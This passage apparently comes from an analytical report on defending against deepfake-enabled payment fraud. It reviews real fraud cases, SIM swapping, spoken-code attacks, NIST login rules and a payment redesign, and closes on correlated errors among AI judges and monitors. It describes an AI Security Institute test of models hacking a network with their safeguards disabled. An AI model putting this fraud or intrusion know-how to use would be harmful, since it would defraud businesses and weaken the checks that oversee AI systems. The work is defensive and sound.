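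The failures may be positively correlated, because some people are more trusting than others and someone who has believed an email may listen less critically to the call. The agents that became more confident after an accomplice's confirmation behaved this way, although people may not. The failures could also be negatively correlated, because each extra message can contradict an earlier one and an employee who finds the email slightly odd may listen more carefully on the phone.

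The studies also leave out other things that would matter in a fraud. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most voice tests use short clips with no context, so it tests synthetic voices in scam-call scripts. None of the voice experiments described here had participants hold a conversation with a clone. Most studies also didn't select their fakes from many attempts. Arisoy and colleagues note that an attacker could do this by showing candidate fakes to viewers and keeping the ones that nobody catches.

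The missing experiment would not have to be very large. Researchers could recruit colleagues who consent to being imitated, send participants a written request and a call that both seem to come from the same person, and mix in genuine requests. Some participants would get only one of the two, to show whether the message affects how people respond to the call. At the rates given above for an alert listener, testing about 200 people with both would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the two failures. A correlation of that size would raise the share of people fooled by both from 17% to 22%, and the call would fool half of the people fooled by the message, instead of 39%.

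## How did recent frauds get past a second channel?

Unlike participants in most experiments, fraud victims have money at stake and may hear from the same impostors by text, phone and video within days. News reports of these frauds show how a second channel came to confirm a false request, and often who chose that channel. They can't be used to estimate the probability that both channels fail together, because nobody counts all the attempts.

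### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. In February 2026 its chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Then someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm phoned to confirm the instruction. Molesini told the finance department to arrange the transfers, and €95 million left the bank. About €36 million is still missing.

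This account comes from two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). They also said the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice.

Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on Corriere della Sera, reports that Molesini knew the lawyer personally, so recognising the voice falsely reassured him. The story was also plausible because the message mentioned technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly, and the amount was normal for this kind of deal at a bank that manages €450 billion.

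*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) adds details from a Milan court's seizure order. The message came from a different number from the one Molesini had for Messina, but its familiar tone persuaded him. The supposed lawyer then asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney, followed by eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper. The first €5 million was sent on the day of the first message.

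Meanwhile, someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive wrote to tell the bank's head of finance and treasury that Molesini would soon ask for urgent, confidential transfers. When Molesini did ask, the treasury head took the request as confirmation.

If Williams has this right, the thieves got past a control that many companies rely on, requiring a second person to take part in a payment. The treasury head was dealing with the real chairman, who believed in the deal, so no one had to imitate Molesini or take over his phone. The same people had deceived both men, so each man's belief seemed to support the other's.

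Molesini already had a different number for Messina. Calling it would probably have ended the fraud on the first day, unless the thieves also controlled Messina's phone.

The alarm came two days later. Williams credits Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, with warning Fideuram that the transfers looked suspicious. Reuters' sources say that Fideuram quickly detected irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities. Both accounts may be true, since Banco BPI's warning could have prompted Fideuram's internal checks.

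The reported sums differ slightly. Reuters' sources put the recovered money at about €53 million, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts it at €59 million, which accounts for the difference. Williams counts €42.6 million returned from Hong Kong and €13.1 million frozen in Portugal, which leaves €39.5 million missing. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same figure for the missing money.

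### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men over an alleged scheme that cost companies more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. Police in Spain and the UK had arrested the three between June and September, and they were awaiting extradition, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The details below are prosecutors' allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

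An employee, often in the accounts department, would receive an email from a supposed chief executive asking for help with a confidential transaction. The group then used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call. The fake executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm, and a member of the group played the lawyer. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the fake lawyer gave the payment instructions.

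Contacting the lawyer resembles an out-of-band check, except that the impostor has chosen whom the employee will ask. The news reports don't explain how employees got the lawyers' contact details, but the group presumably supplied them, since the law firm's published number would have led to the real firm.

Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that the group sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign before the calls. This adds another apparent confirmation with little extra work. A genuine email from a signature service shows that somebody used the service, not that the sender is the chief executive.

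One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* that it was designed to convince victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

The scheme didn't always work. In October 2024, an employee at a New York investment firm authorised a transfer of $2.85 million after impostors posing as the chief executive and a lawyer made contact. The firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment. Edelson doesn't explain what made the department suspicious, so this isn't evidence for a callback, but the impostors apparently hadn't been talking to the people who stopped the payment.

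Most attempts must have failed. The group targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. ABC News lists losses for six victims, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. These losses total $31.9 million, an average of about $5.3 million. If the other victims lost the same amount on average, about 24 victims would account for the whole $129 million. With 2,000 targets, that would be about one success in 80 attempts. The real number of victims could be much higher, since prosecutors may have selected the larger losses, but a scheme like this can make a lot of money even if nearly every company sees through it.

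### Arup, two politicians and Ferrari

The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but then joined a video conference in which the company's finance chief appeared to confirm the request. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake, and that they gave orders without really conversing with the employee. The fraud was discovered only when the employee contacted head office, after the money was gone.

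The employee was right to doubt the request at first, but the video call overcame that doubt. A confirmation from the adversary can therefore be worse than none, because an employee left in doubt may ask somebody else or refuse to pay.

In a fraud in Italy in early 2025, callers posing as Defence Minister Guido Crosetto and his staff asked wealthy business people for money to free journalists supposedly held captive in the Middle East. ANSA's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025) reports that investigators questioned people who had spoken by phone to the false minister, a false general or other supposed staff. The businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million, which was later recovered, according to Reuters. L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto* reports that two other prominent business families also filed complaints.

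Crosetto, the real minister, said publicly that he learned of the scheme when a friend called him to ask why his office wanted the friend's mobile number.

In mid-2025, someone used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in text and voice. The Washington Post, citing a State Department cable, reported that the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, through the messaging app Signal. At least two of them received voicemails. Officials called the attempts unsuccessful.

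The Rubio case shows that one impostor can imitate a person in both text and voice, but it provides little evidence about second channels. It isn't clear that any one target received both a text and a voicemail. Even if someone did, both would have come from the same Signal account, and anyone can give a Signal account a misleading display name.

A personal question stopped an attempted fraud at Ferrari in July 2024. Bloomberg reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition, and then a call in a convincing imitation of Vigna's voice. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

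The impostor had chosen the channel in that case too, but the executive chose a question that tested what the caller knew rather than how the caller sounded. An impostor who had been reading Vigna's messages might have been able to answer it.

| Case | First message | Confirmation | Who chose the confirming channel | What exposed the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, 2026 | WhatsApp from a false group chief executive | Call in a lawyer's cloned voice, then documents | Impostors | Suspicious transfers, after payment |
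| US indictment, 2024–2026 (alleged) | Email from a false chief executive | AI voice or video call, then a false lawyer | Impostors | Not reported for most victims; an operations department in New York |
| Arup, 2024 | Message about a secret transaction | Video call with false colleagues | Impostors | Employee contacted head office, after payment |
| False Italian minister, 2025 | Call from supposed ministry staff | Calls from a false minister or general | Impostors | A friend called the real minister |
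| Rubio, 2025 | Text or voicemail on Signal | None known | No one | Not made public |
| Ferrari, 2024 | WhatsApp from a false chief executive | Call in the executive's cloned voice | Impostors | A personal question |

### Did an independent check ever fail?

In every case where the confirmation is known, the impostors supplied it. Much like the AI agent that paid for a false family holiday, the victims received several messages that agreed because they came from one source.

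Such a confirmation is weak evidence that a deal is real. Suppose a bank chairman thinks there is a 50% chance that a message is fraudulent. A lawyer will call with probability 0.9 if the deal is real, and a false lawyer will call with the same probability if it is a well-organised fraud. The chance of fraud is therefore still 50% after the call.

Now suppose the chairman calls the chief executive on a number he already had. He again hears yes with probability 0.9 if the deal is real, but with probability only 0.05 if it is a fraud, because the thief would have to control the line. After a yes, the chance of fraud is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%, even if the voice sounds no more familiar than the lawyer's did.

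The treasury head at Fideuram is the main exception. If Williams's account is correct, the request from the chairman, Molesini, really came from him. That check was separate from the thieves' own messages, but it wasn't independent and it failed, because the thieves had already deceived Molesini. Calling him back on a known number would not have helped either, because he would have confirmed the request. The treasury head needed to reach the real Messina, or the chief executive named as the sender of the message to the treasury.

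None of the accounts describes a victim who called a known number and heard an impostor answer. This fits the idea that thieves avoid independent checks rather than defeat them, but it is weak evidence that such checks work. Targets sent money in four of the cases in the table, if the US scheme counts as one. Suppose that one target in five makes a proper callback, but that callbacks are useless and those who make them are fooled as often as everyone else. On average, one successful fraud in five would then include a defeated callback, and the chance that four successful frauds include none would be 0.8⁴, or 41%.

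The impostors' demands for secrecy are better evidence. At Fideuram and the New York firm, they asked for a confidentiality agreement, and the alleged "Lawyer Call" script discouraged victims from talking to colleagues. Such demands make an impostor somewhat less credible, since many employees have learned to treat them as a warning sign. Thieves would have less reason to take that risk if they expected the fraud to go undetected when a victim talked to someone the thieves hadn't chosen. But secrecy also suits a story about a takeover, so the demands may partly be there for realism.

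Those who exposed the frauds also tended to be outside the conversation the impostors had arranged. They included a bank in Portugal, an operations department in New York, Arup's head office and the real Italian minister. Two of the four intervened only after large sums had been paid. A company would do better to involve such an outsider before it pays, and requiring this would also give an employee a reason to break a promise of secrecy.

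### Which frauds become public?

The Fideuram fraud took place in February and became public in late September, when Corriere della Sera reported on the investigation. Molesini had resigned in March, citing personal reasons. Both banks declined to comment to Reuters. The case might have stayed private without a criminal investigation and a leak.

Milan prosecutors are investigating at least two more frauds against banks that involved cloned voices. In one, a manager allegedly authorised about €24 million in transfers in May 2026. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million. il Giornale reports that both investigations followed complaints from the banks, and that prosecutors have not so far linked the two cases to each other or to Fideuram. A bank that recovered its money quickly, or feared for its reputation, would have less reason to file a complaint.

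Because of this selection, successful callbacks are probably much more common than the news suggests. If an employee makes a routine callback and the real executive knows nothing about the payment, the company has lost nothing and may not tell anybody, whereas an attempt stopped by a clever question makes a better story. But a company that lost millions despite following its procedure exactly would have an incentive to say so, because that would help excuse its staff. The lack of such reports is therefore slightly more informative, although nobody has measured how often companies stay silent.

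Reports may also exaggerate the part that AI played. Victims who have lost millions would rather believe that a perfect copy fooled them than a competent actor, and few of these cases have a recording that outsiders can examine. Fraudsters were using the same basic story before voice cloning software was this good. Williams mentions an American man who was sentenced to 43 months in 2018 for his part in a group that impersonated executives and asked employees to pay for secret takeovers. AI was probably necessary at Fideuram, because the chairman knew the lawyer's voice, but someone posing as a lawyer the victim has never met needs only a good script.

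Surveys include companies that don't make the news, but many are paid for by businesses with something to sell. Pindrop, which sells software for detecting synthetic voices, surveyed more than 250 US security leaders for a report published in September 2026. According to *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026), 74% had encountered a suspected deepfake attack in the previous year, and a quarter of those had lost more than $1 million. These figures imply that more than one company in six lost over $1 million to deepfakes in a single year.

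That would be a very high rate, and there are reasons to doubt it. The 74% counts suspected attacks, which may include bad phone lines and ordinary scams. The losses include staff time and cleanup costs as well as stolen money. Palmer's article describes the $1 million as a company's total loss in one place and as the loss from a single incident in another. Security leaders who have had trouble with deepfakes may also be more willing to answer a survey about them.

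Official counts come from agencies with no product to promote. Italy's financial intelligence unit (UIF, 2026) linked just over 9,000 suspicious transaction reports to fraud in 2021 and more than 30,000 in 2025. Its requests for help in tracing and recovering money abroad also grew by more than half in 2025. But the reports cover every kind of fraud, with or without AI, and their number can rise because banks have become more watchful.

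None of these figures separates victims who checked through a channel they chose themselves from victims who used one the fraudster gave them. After every fraud or foiled attempt, banks and police could collect this by asking whether anyone called a number they already knew, and who answered.

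## Which second channels remain independent of the first?

A thief who has the chief executive's unlocked phone can send the email and answer the callback, and may also receive texts and login codes on it.

Suppose the invented company receives 1,000 fraudulent emails that its accounts staff believe. In 50 cases, the thief also has the chief executive's phone and can imitate the executive's voice. A callback fails in all 50, and in 1% of the other cases because a distracted executive says yes without listening, so about 60 frauds succeed. If the company also texted a code to the same phone, the 50 thieves who have it would still succeed, even if the code stopped everyone else. A less reliable check on a separate device, which fails one time in ten, would leave only about six frauds.

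Channels on separate devices can still depend on the same login. Many companies give each employee one login for email, chat, internet calls and payment software. When employees lose the device they log in with, they call the help desk, which resets the password and registers a new device. A thief who persuades the help desk to do this for the chief executive's account gets access to every channel that uses that login.

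Phone companies have a similar weakness. In *SIM swapping*, a thief persuades or bribes a phone company's staff to move a customer's number to a SIM card that the thief holds. The customer's phone loses service, and the thief receives the customer's calls and texts, including login codes and password-reset links. Researchers have identified 17 websites where a swap was enough to take over an account without the password. According to the FBI, US victims lost more than $68 million to SIM swapping in 2021. Some attackers can also intercept texts without a swap by exploiting weaknesses in the signalling system that phone companies use to route messages to one another.

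In many SIM swaps and help-desk frauds, the thief only has to pass for a customer or an employee for a few minutes to get staff to hand over the line or the account. A cloned voice therefore threatens any channel that somebody can transfer on the basis of a phone call, even if nobody uses that channel for talking.

### Codes by phone and email

Codes sent over the phone network, by text or voice call, are the only login method that NIST's 2025 guidelines label "restricted". An organisation that uses them must offer at least one unrestricted alternative, explain the risks to users, acknowledge that those risks will probably grow, and plan for when NIST no longer accepts the method.

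Other rules limit what a thief can do with a code. Each code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. The service must also cap the number of wrong guesses, and sending a new code doesn't reset the count.

These rules make guessing hard, but they don't stop a thief who asks for the code. A user who types a password and a texted code into a fake login page gives both to the thief, who can enter them on the real site within seconds without compromising the phone. NIST therefore doesn't count any code that people type by hand as *phishing-resistant*, a term it reserves for methods that protect users even when they aren't vigilant.

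NIST prohibits using email for logins but allows it for account recovery, where an emailed code can remain valid for 24 hours. It also prohibits services from identifying users by voice, but permits face and fingerprint matching when combined with a physical device. NIST is cautious about biometrics in general because physical traits aren't secrets, and other people can often copy them without consent.

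### An intruder on the company network

With a separate desk phone, the chief executive would no longer receive both emails and callbacks on one mobile. But many offices run their phones, email and payment software on the same network, and an intruder who controls that network may control all three.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

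The network, called Zero Energy, followed many standard defensive practices. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute planted no weakness for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

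Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit how much the models help public users with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching. A configuration mistake also let the models start with more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside.

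Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models had no internet access, and that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A small network offers fewer ways in but is easier to explore. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because they don't show the most the models can do.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, but this applies only to the one network under the same conditions. Zero Energy represented a commercial research company, and the models did not have to persuade a phone company to move a number, answer a callback in somebody's voice or get money past a bank's controls, so the test provides no evidence about phones or banks. It also does not show that the models could have stayed hidden from a security team long enough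 to wait for a payment.

The result weakens the case for treating two channels as independent when both run on one company network. Even at a hundred times GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a real intrusion would cost less than $17,000, which is small compared with the sums in recent frauds. The models that succeeded are also new, so a company's past experience of intrusions may be a poor guide to future ones.

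### Codes that callers read aloud

Zimmermann warned in 1996 of an eavesdropper who sits between the callers on an encrypted call and agrees on a separate encryption key with each. To detect this, both phones display a short code computed from the key exchange, and the callers read their codes to each other. If someone is in the middle, the codes will almost certainly differ. The attacker's chance of producing a match is at most 2⁻ᵏ for a k-bit code, or about one in a million for a 20-bit code.

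But the callers read the codes over the same call they are trying to check, so the eavesdropper can replace what each of them hears. The spoken code is a separate channel only because the speaker is hard to imitate.

*Exchanging Keys with Authentication and Identity Protection for Secure Voice Communication* (2022) uses a program called Tamarin to check a calling protocol against an adversary who controls the network and can steal signing keys. Spoken codes are enough to keep the call's encryption key secret, but without any authentication the key isn't safe. The result for spoken codes depends on the assumptions that the callers can identify each other by voice and that the adversary can hear the codes but can't change them.

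Zimmermann's warning was about a human imitator. The blog post *Zphone and the "rich little attack"*, whose title refers to the impressionist Rich Little, discusses the danger to his later calling program. Callers could compare codes at any point in a series of conversations, so an eavesdropper had to be on every call to stay hidden. Software can keep this up without tiring, unlike a human impressionist.

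Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, built two automated attacks. One rearranges recordings of the victim reading earlier codes, and the other produces new codes in the victim's voice from less than three minutes of overheard speech. In both, the eavesdropper replaces only the codes and passes on the rest of the conversation unchanged. A personal question wouldn't help, because the real person would answer it.

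The thirty people in the listening test could tell a different voice from a familiar one about 80% of the time, but did worse against the two attacks. Shirvanian and Saxena also cite earlier experiments in which listeners recognised a speaker 31% of the time from the word "hello", 66% from a full sentence and 98% from a two-and-a-half-minute passage. Short codes are quick to compare, but listeners hear very little of the speaker's voice.

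People also make mistakes when they compare the codes. *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2015) tested both tasks with 128 people online and found that, with a two-word code, an attacker could stay undetected about 30% of the time. If each word comes from a list of 256 and people made no mistakes, the attacker would have one chance in 65,536. Better encryption would not close this gap because it comes from human error.

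The problem also affects Zoom's encrypted meetings, where the host reads a numerical code aloud and the other participants compare it with the one on their screens. *VOICE-ZEUS* (Alatawi and Saxena, 2023) showed in simulations that someone who had recorded a host's digits in one meeting could rearrange them into the code for another. The paper attributes this to the lack of any separate channel for exchanging the code. Its evaluation measured how closely the rearranged voice matched the original, not whether colleagues in a real meeting would believe it.

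*CCCP* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2017) proposes having the phone transcribe the spoken code and compare it automatically. This removes human error in comparing the codes, but a person still has to judge whether the voice is genuine.

*CallShield* (2026) checks for a secret key shared by the two callers' devices instead of checking the voice. One device sends a fresh random challenge within the call's audio, and the other proves that it holds the key by computing the right response. A perfect voice clone fails without the key, and so does a recording of an earlier response. The computation takes about a millisecond, but the exchange takes 63 seconds on average. An employee might wait that long before approving a large payment. But if the key is on the chief executive's phone, anyone who controls the phone may also be able to use the key.

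### What would a thief need for each check?

Some checks still work against perfect imitation, and others still work when a thief controls the phone.

| Check | What a thief needs | What it may share with the email |
|---|---|---|
| Callback to a known number | Control of the line and a convincing voice | The phone, the company network or the source of the number |
| Agreed secret | The secret, or a way to relay it | The mailbox where somebody stored it |
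| Hardware key or signed approval | The key and its PIN, or an owner who signs a false request | The computer that displays the request |
| Second approver | Two people who believe the story | The email, if both of them rely on it |
| Meeting in person | An accomplice who can pass for the real person | The message that arranged the meeting |
| Delay | Nobody noticing in time | The people who would have to notice |
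| Signed media record | A signing device or account, or a viewer who doesn't check | The device that recorded and sent the file |

A callback takes little effort and stops most thieves who can only imitate someone, but it depends on the list of numbers being correct. A thief might write two months before the fraud to say that the chief executive has a new mobile number. If somebody updates the list, an employee who later follows the callback rules will reach the thief. NIST treats a change of registered phone number as adding a new way to log in, so the user has to log in first and the service has to send a notice by an independent route. A company can apply the same rule to its own list.

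An agreed secret, such as a word that the chief executive and the employee chose in person, still works when an attacker copies the voice perfectly. But an eavesdropper who hears the word once can reuse it. A printed card of single-use codes prevents this.

A shared list of codes doesn't prevent a relay attack. A thief impersonating the chief executive to an employee can phone the real chief executive while posing as the employee, ask for the next code, and repeat it to the employee on another line. The chief executive should therefore give a code only after hearing the amount and the account number, and only on a call to a number that both sides already knew.

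A *hardware key* is a small device that signs requests with a secret it never reveals. For a login, the signature can include the website's name, so a fake page receives a signature that the real site will reject. NIST requires this protection at its highest level of login security, along with a secret that can't leave the device. Some keys instead sync between a user's devices through a cloud account, which is convenient, but a thief who takes over that account may get the key too.

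Logging in with a key doesn't protect the payment. Malicious software on the computer could wait until the chief executive has logged in and then change the account number. A signed approval is better because the signature covers the amount and the account number. The key should display both on its own screen, since a compromised computer can show one payment and submit another for signature.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the key's owner knew the truth. The deceived chairman of Fideuram would probably have signed the payments.

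A second approver can catch the first one's mistake only by relying on other evidence. If both approvers read the same email, or the second trusts the first one's judgement, one convincing story can get a thief both approvals. The second approver could instead look for a contract and a record of the work, without seeing the email. The two approvals can still fail together if the second approver works for the chief executive and is afraid to refuse.

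Meeting in person defeats imitation by voice, video and text. It is too slow for most payments, but a company can meet a supplier once to exchange phone numbers, codes or keys and then use these remotely for years. Meeting works less well with strangers, because an accomplice can come and claim to be a partner at a law firm, and the company still has to confirm that with the firm.

A delay gives people time to notice a fraud. If somebody outside the fraud has a 20% chance of noticing it each day, a three-day delay stops about half of the frauds. If nobody outside knows about the payment, the delay stops none. The warning at Fideuram reportedly came from a bank that had already received some of the money, so a delay alone would have postponed the warning along with the payment. So the company also has to use the delay to tell somebody the thief didn't choose. A delay is more useful by itself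 against a SIM swap, because the owner may notice that the phone has stopped working.

Signed media records are the weakest of these checks for payments. A camera or editing program digitally signs a photo or video, along with a record of its origin and edits. A valid signature can show that the file hasn't changed since a particular device signed it. But a camera can film a screen showing a fake. Many genuine files also have no signature, so a missing one proves little. The records are mainly useful for finished files rather than live calls. They can help against imitation, as can asking a caller to turn their head, but they do nothing against a thief who controls the real person's signing device.

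### Enrolment, recovery and skipped checks

The main objection to stronger checks is that a thief can get around them without breaking the key. The thief can register a false key or phone number at the start, persuade a help desk to replace a real one later, or wait for an employee who is too busy to check.

Account recovery can cancel almost all of a security key's benefit. Suppose a thief can defeat the key itself in one in 100,000 attempts, but can persuade the help desk to replace it in one in 100. Either route is enough to get in, so the thief succeeds in about one in 100 attempts, and making the key ten times harder to defeat would barely change that rate.

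Skipping a check has a similar effect. Let s be the share of cases in which the employee skips it, and q the probability that it fails when the employee does it properly. Its actual failure probability is then:

s + (1 − s)q

With s = 0.1 and q = 0.001, this is about 0.101, roughly a hundred times the check's nominal failure rate. The thief can also choose when to ask. If employees skip one check in ten overall but half of those due late on a Friday, the check fails about half the time for a request sent then.

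This objection is right about where strong checks fail, but the checks are still useful because they force the thief to attack rarer events, which the company has time to examine slowly. A company that makes 20,000 payments a year can't arrange a meeting for each one, but if it replaces only five lost keys a year, it can ask each owner to come to the office with identification. It can also tell several people about each replacement, and they are more likely to read five notices than 20,000.

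NIST applies the same idea to websites. At its middle security level, a user who has lost access must provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods (such as one the user printed at enrolment and one the service sends during recovery), provide one recovery code and log in with a remaining device or password, or prove their identity again. The service must also notify the user after any recovery and allow at least two notification addresses per account.

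These rules are better than accepting one emailed link, but they don't guarantee independence. NIST puts recovery codes sent by email, text, phone and post into one category, so an emailed code and a texted code don't count as two methods. Yet the second option appears to accept an emailed recovery code with a texted login code, and both may arrive on one phone. NIST also allows a service to design its own recovery method, such as a conversation with staff, if it documents a risk analysis. The quality of that analysis then determines whether the help desk is a weak point.

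Software can make a check harder to skip. If the payment program will not release money without two valid signatures, an employee in a hurry can't do without one. But some genuine payments will be urgent when the chief executive is on a flight, so the company needs an exception, and thieves will try to use it. The exception should require two other people to sign, because requiring only a call to the help desk would bring back the weakness that the two signatures were meant to remove.

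People can also become less careful when they have more requests to approve. NIST describes attackers who send a user repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop. A company should reserve its strongest checks for new bank accounts and unusually large sums, because someone who signs four hundred requests a week probably can't read each one.

### The Friday payment again

The invented company could redesign its original process for the Friday payment as follows.

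1. The email starts the process but authorises nothing. The employee enters the amount and the account number into the payment program.
2. The employee calls the supplier on the number in the signed contract and asks the supplier to read out the new account number.
3. The chief executive reads the amount and account number on a hardware key with its own screen, and signs them. The key stays apart from the chief executive's phone.
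4. A manager in another department, who hasn't seen the email, checks the contract and the record of delivery before signing with a second key.
5. Because the account is new, the program holds the money for two working days. It notifies both the chief executive and the supplier, and either can stop the payment.

The supplier plays a larger part than in the original process because it knows whether it has changed banks. The chief executive can confirm that the company wants to pay but may not know which account is correct.

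| What the thief has | Email and callback | Redesigned process |
|---|---|---|
| Imitations of the chief executive's emails and voice | The real chief executive answers and refuses | The chief executive doesn't sign |
| The chief executive's phone and voice | The fraud succeeds | The thief still lacks both keys |
| The trust of the real chief executive | The fraud succeeds | The supplier and the manager can still object |
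| Control of the company network | The fraud may succeed | The fraud may succeed if the payment program is on that network |

The redesign delays genuine payments. One that the company approves late on a Friday goes out the following Tuesday at the earliest, and suppliers with cash problems won't like it. Most payments go to accounts that the company has used before, so limiting the delay to new accounts leaves most payments unaffected.

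Several shared dependencies remain:

- **The payment program.** It checks both signatures and enforces the delay, so an intruder or a dishonest administrator who changes its rules can defeat all of these protections together.
- **Enrolment.** If one administrator registers both keys, a thief who deceives that administrator can replace both. Two administrators should register them separately.
- **The keys' manufacturer.** One design flaw could affect both keys. Two makers would reduce this risk, though the company would then have to keep track of flaws in two products.
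- **The contract file.** The employee takes the supplier's phone number from it, and the manager uses it to decide whether the payment makes sense. Someone who can alter the file can mislead both.
- **The supplier's own channels.** The person who answers the phone may rely on a thief's email, as in J.P. Morgan's scenario, so the employee should ask how that person knows the account number.
- **The chief executive's authority.** The employee and the manager may both give way if a deceived chief executive insists that the rules don't apply this time.

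The company can reduce its dependence on the payment program by asking the bank to check the signatures too. The bank would keep its own record of which keys are valid and refuse any payment without both signatures, even if the company's program had approved it. This helps only if the bank doesn't accept replacement keys based on just an email or a call from the company.

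## Do AI systems that check one another make the same mistakes?

In the redesigned payment process, the manager's signature adds protection because the manager hasn't seen the email. A company that uses several AI models as checkers might buy them from different developers to get similar protection, but this works only if the models are wrong about different cases.

Developers use AI models as checkers mainly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and the outputs that need rating keep getting longer and more complex. A *judge* is a model that scores another model's answers, either to measure that model's ability or to provide feedback for its training. A *monitor* does similar work on an agent's actions. Some developers keep a training example only if enough judges agree on it. If the judges make the same mistake, their agreement makes it look well confirmed, and training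 can pass the mistake on to the next model.

### Why agreement says little about shared errors

Suppose two monitors each label the same 1,000 code changes "safe" or "harmful", and each is right about 900 of them. If their errors are independent, both are right about 810 changes and both are wrong about 10, so they agree on 820. If they are instead both wrong about 60, they are both right about 860 and agree on 920. Agreement rises only from 82% to 92%, but the number of changes that both get wrong rises sixfold.

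The same agreement rate can mean different things depending on how accurate the monitors are. Two independent monitors that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases by chance alone. Two that are each right 60% of the time would agree by chance on only 52%, so if they agreed on 82%, they would share many errors.

A measure called *error consistency* corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

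It gives 0 for the accurate pair that agrees on 82% of cases, 0.56 for the pair that agrees on 92%, and 0.63 for the less accurate pair that agrees on 82%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapt the error consistency formula to multiple-choice questions and call the result CAPA. Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability a model gives to each option. If two models split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options, comparing only their top choices would miss that their probabilities are almost the same.

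Observed agreement in CAPA is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. If every question has n options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, then:

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Two independent models that each have an accuracy of 0.9 on four-option questions would be expected to agree on a fraction of about 0.813 of them. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a higher value means that their mistakes are more alike.

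### Shared errors across developers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and again found strongly correlated errors.

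Some of the excess probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which act like Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs.

Sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger. On the larger one, where the models' designs were public, sharing an architecture added 7.6 points. Accuracy could matter more than either. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two mediocre models from the same company.

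Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after CAPA's correction. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The cause is still unknown, and all the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

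### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. In a separate test, they measured how similar the judges were to the models, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

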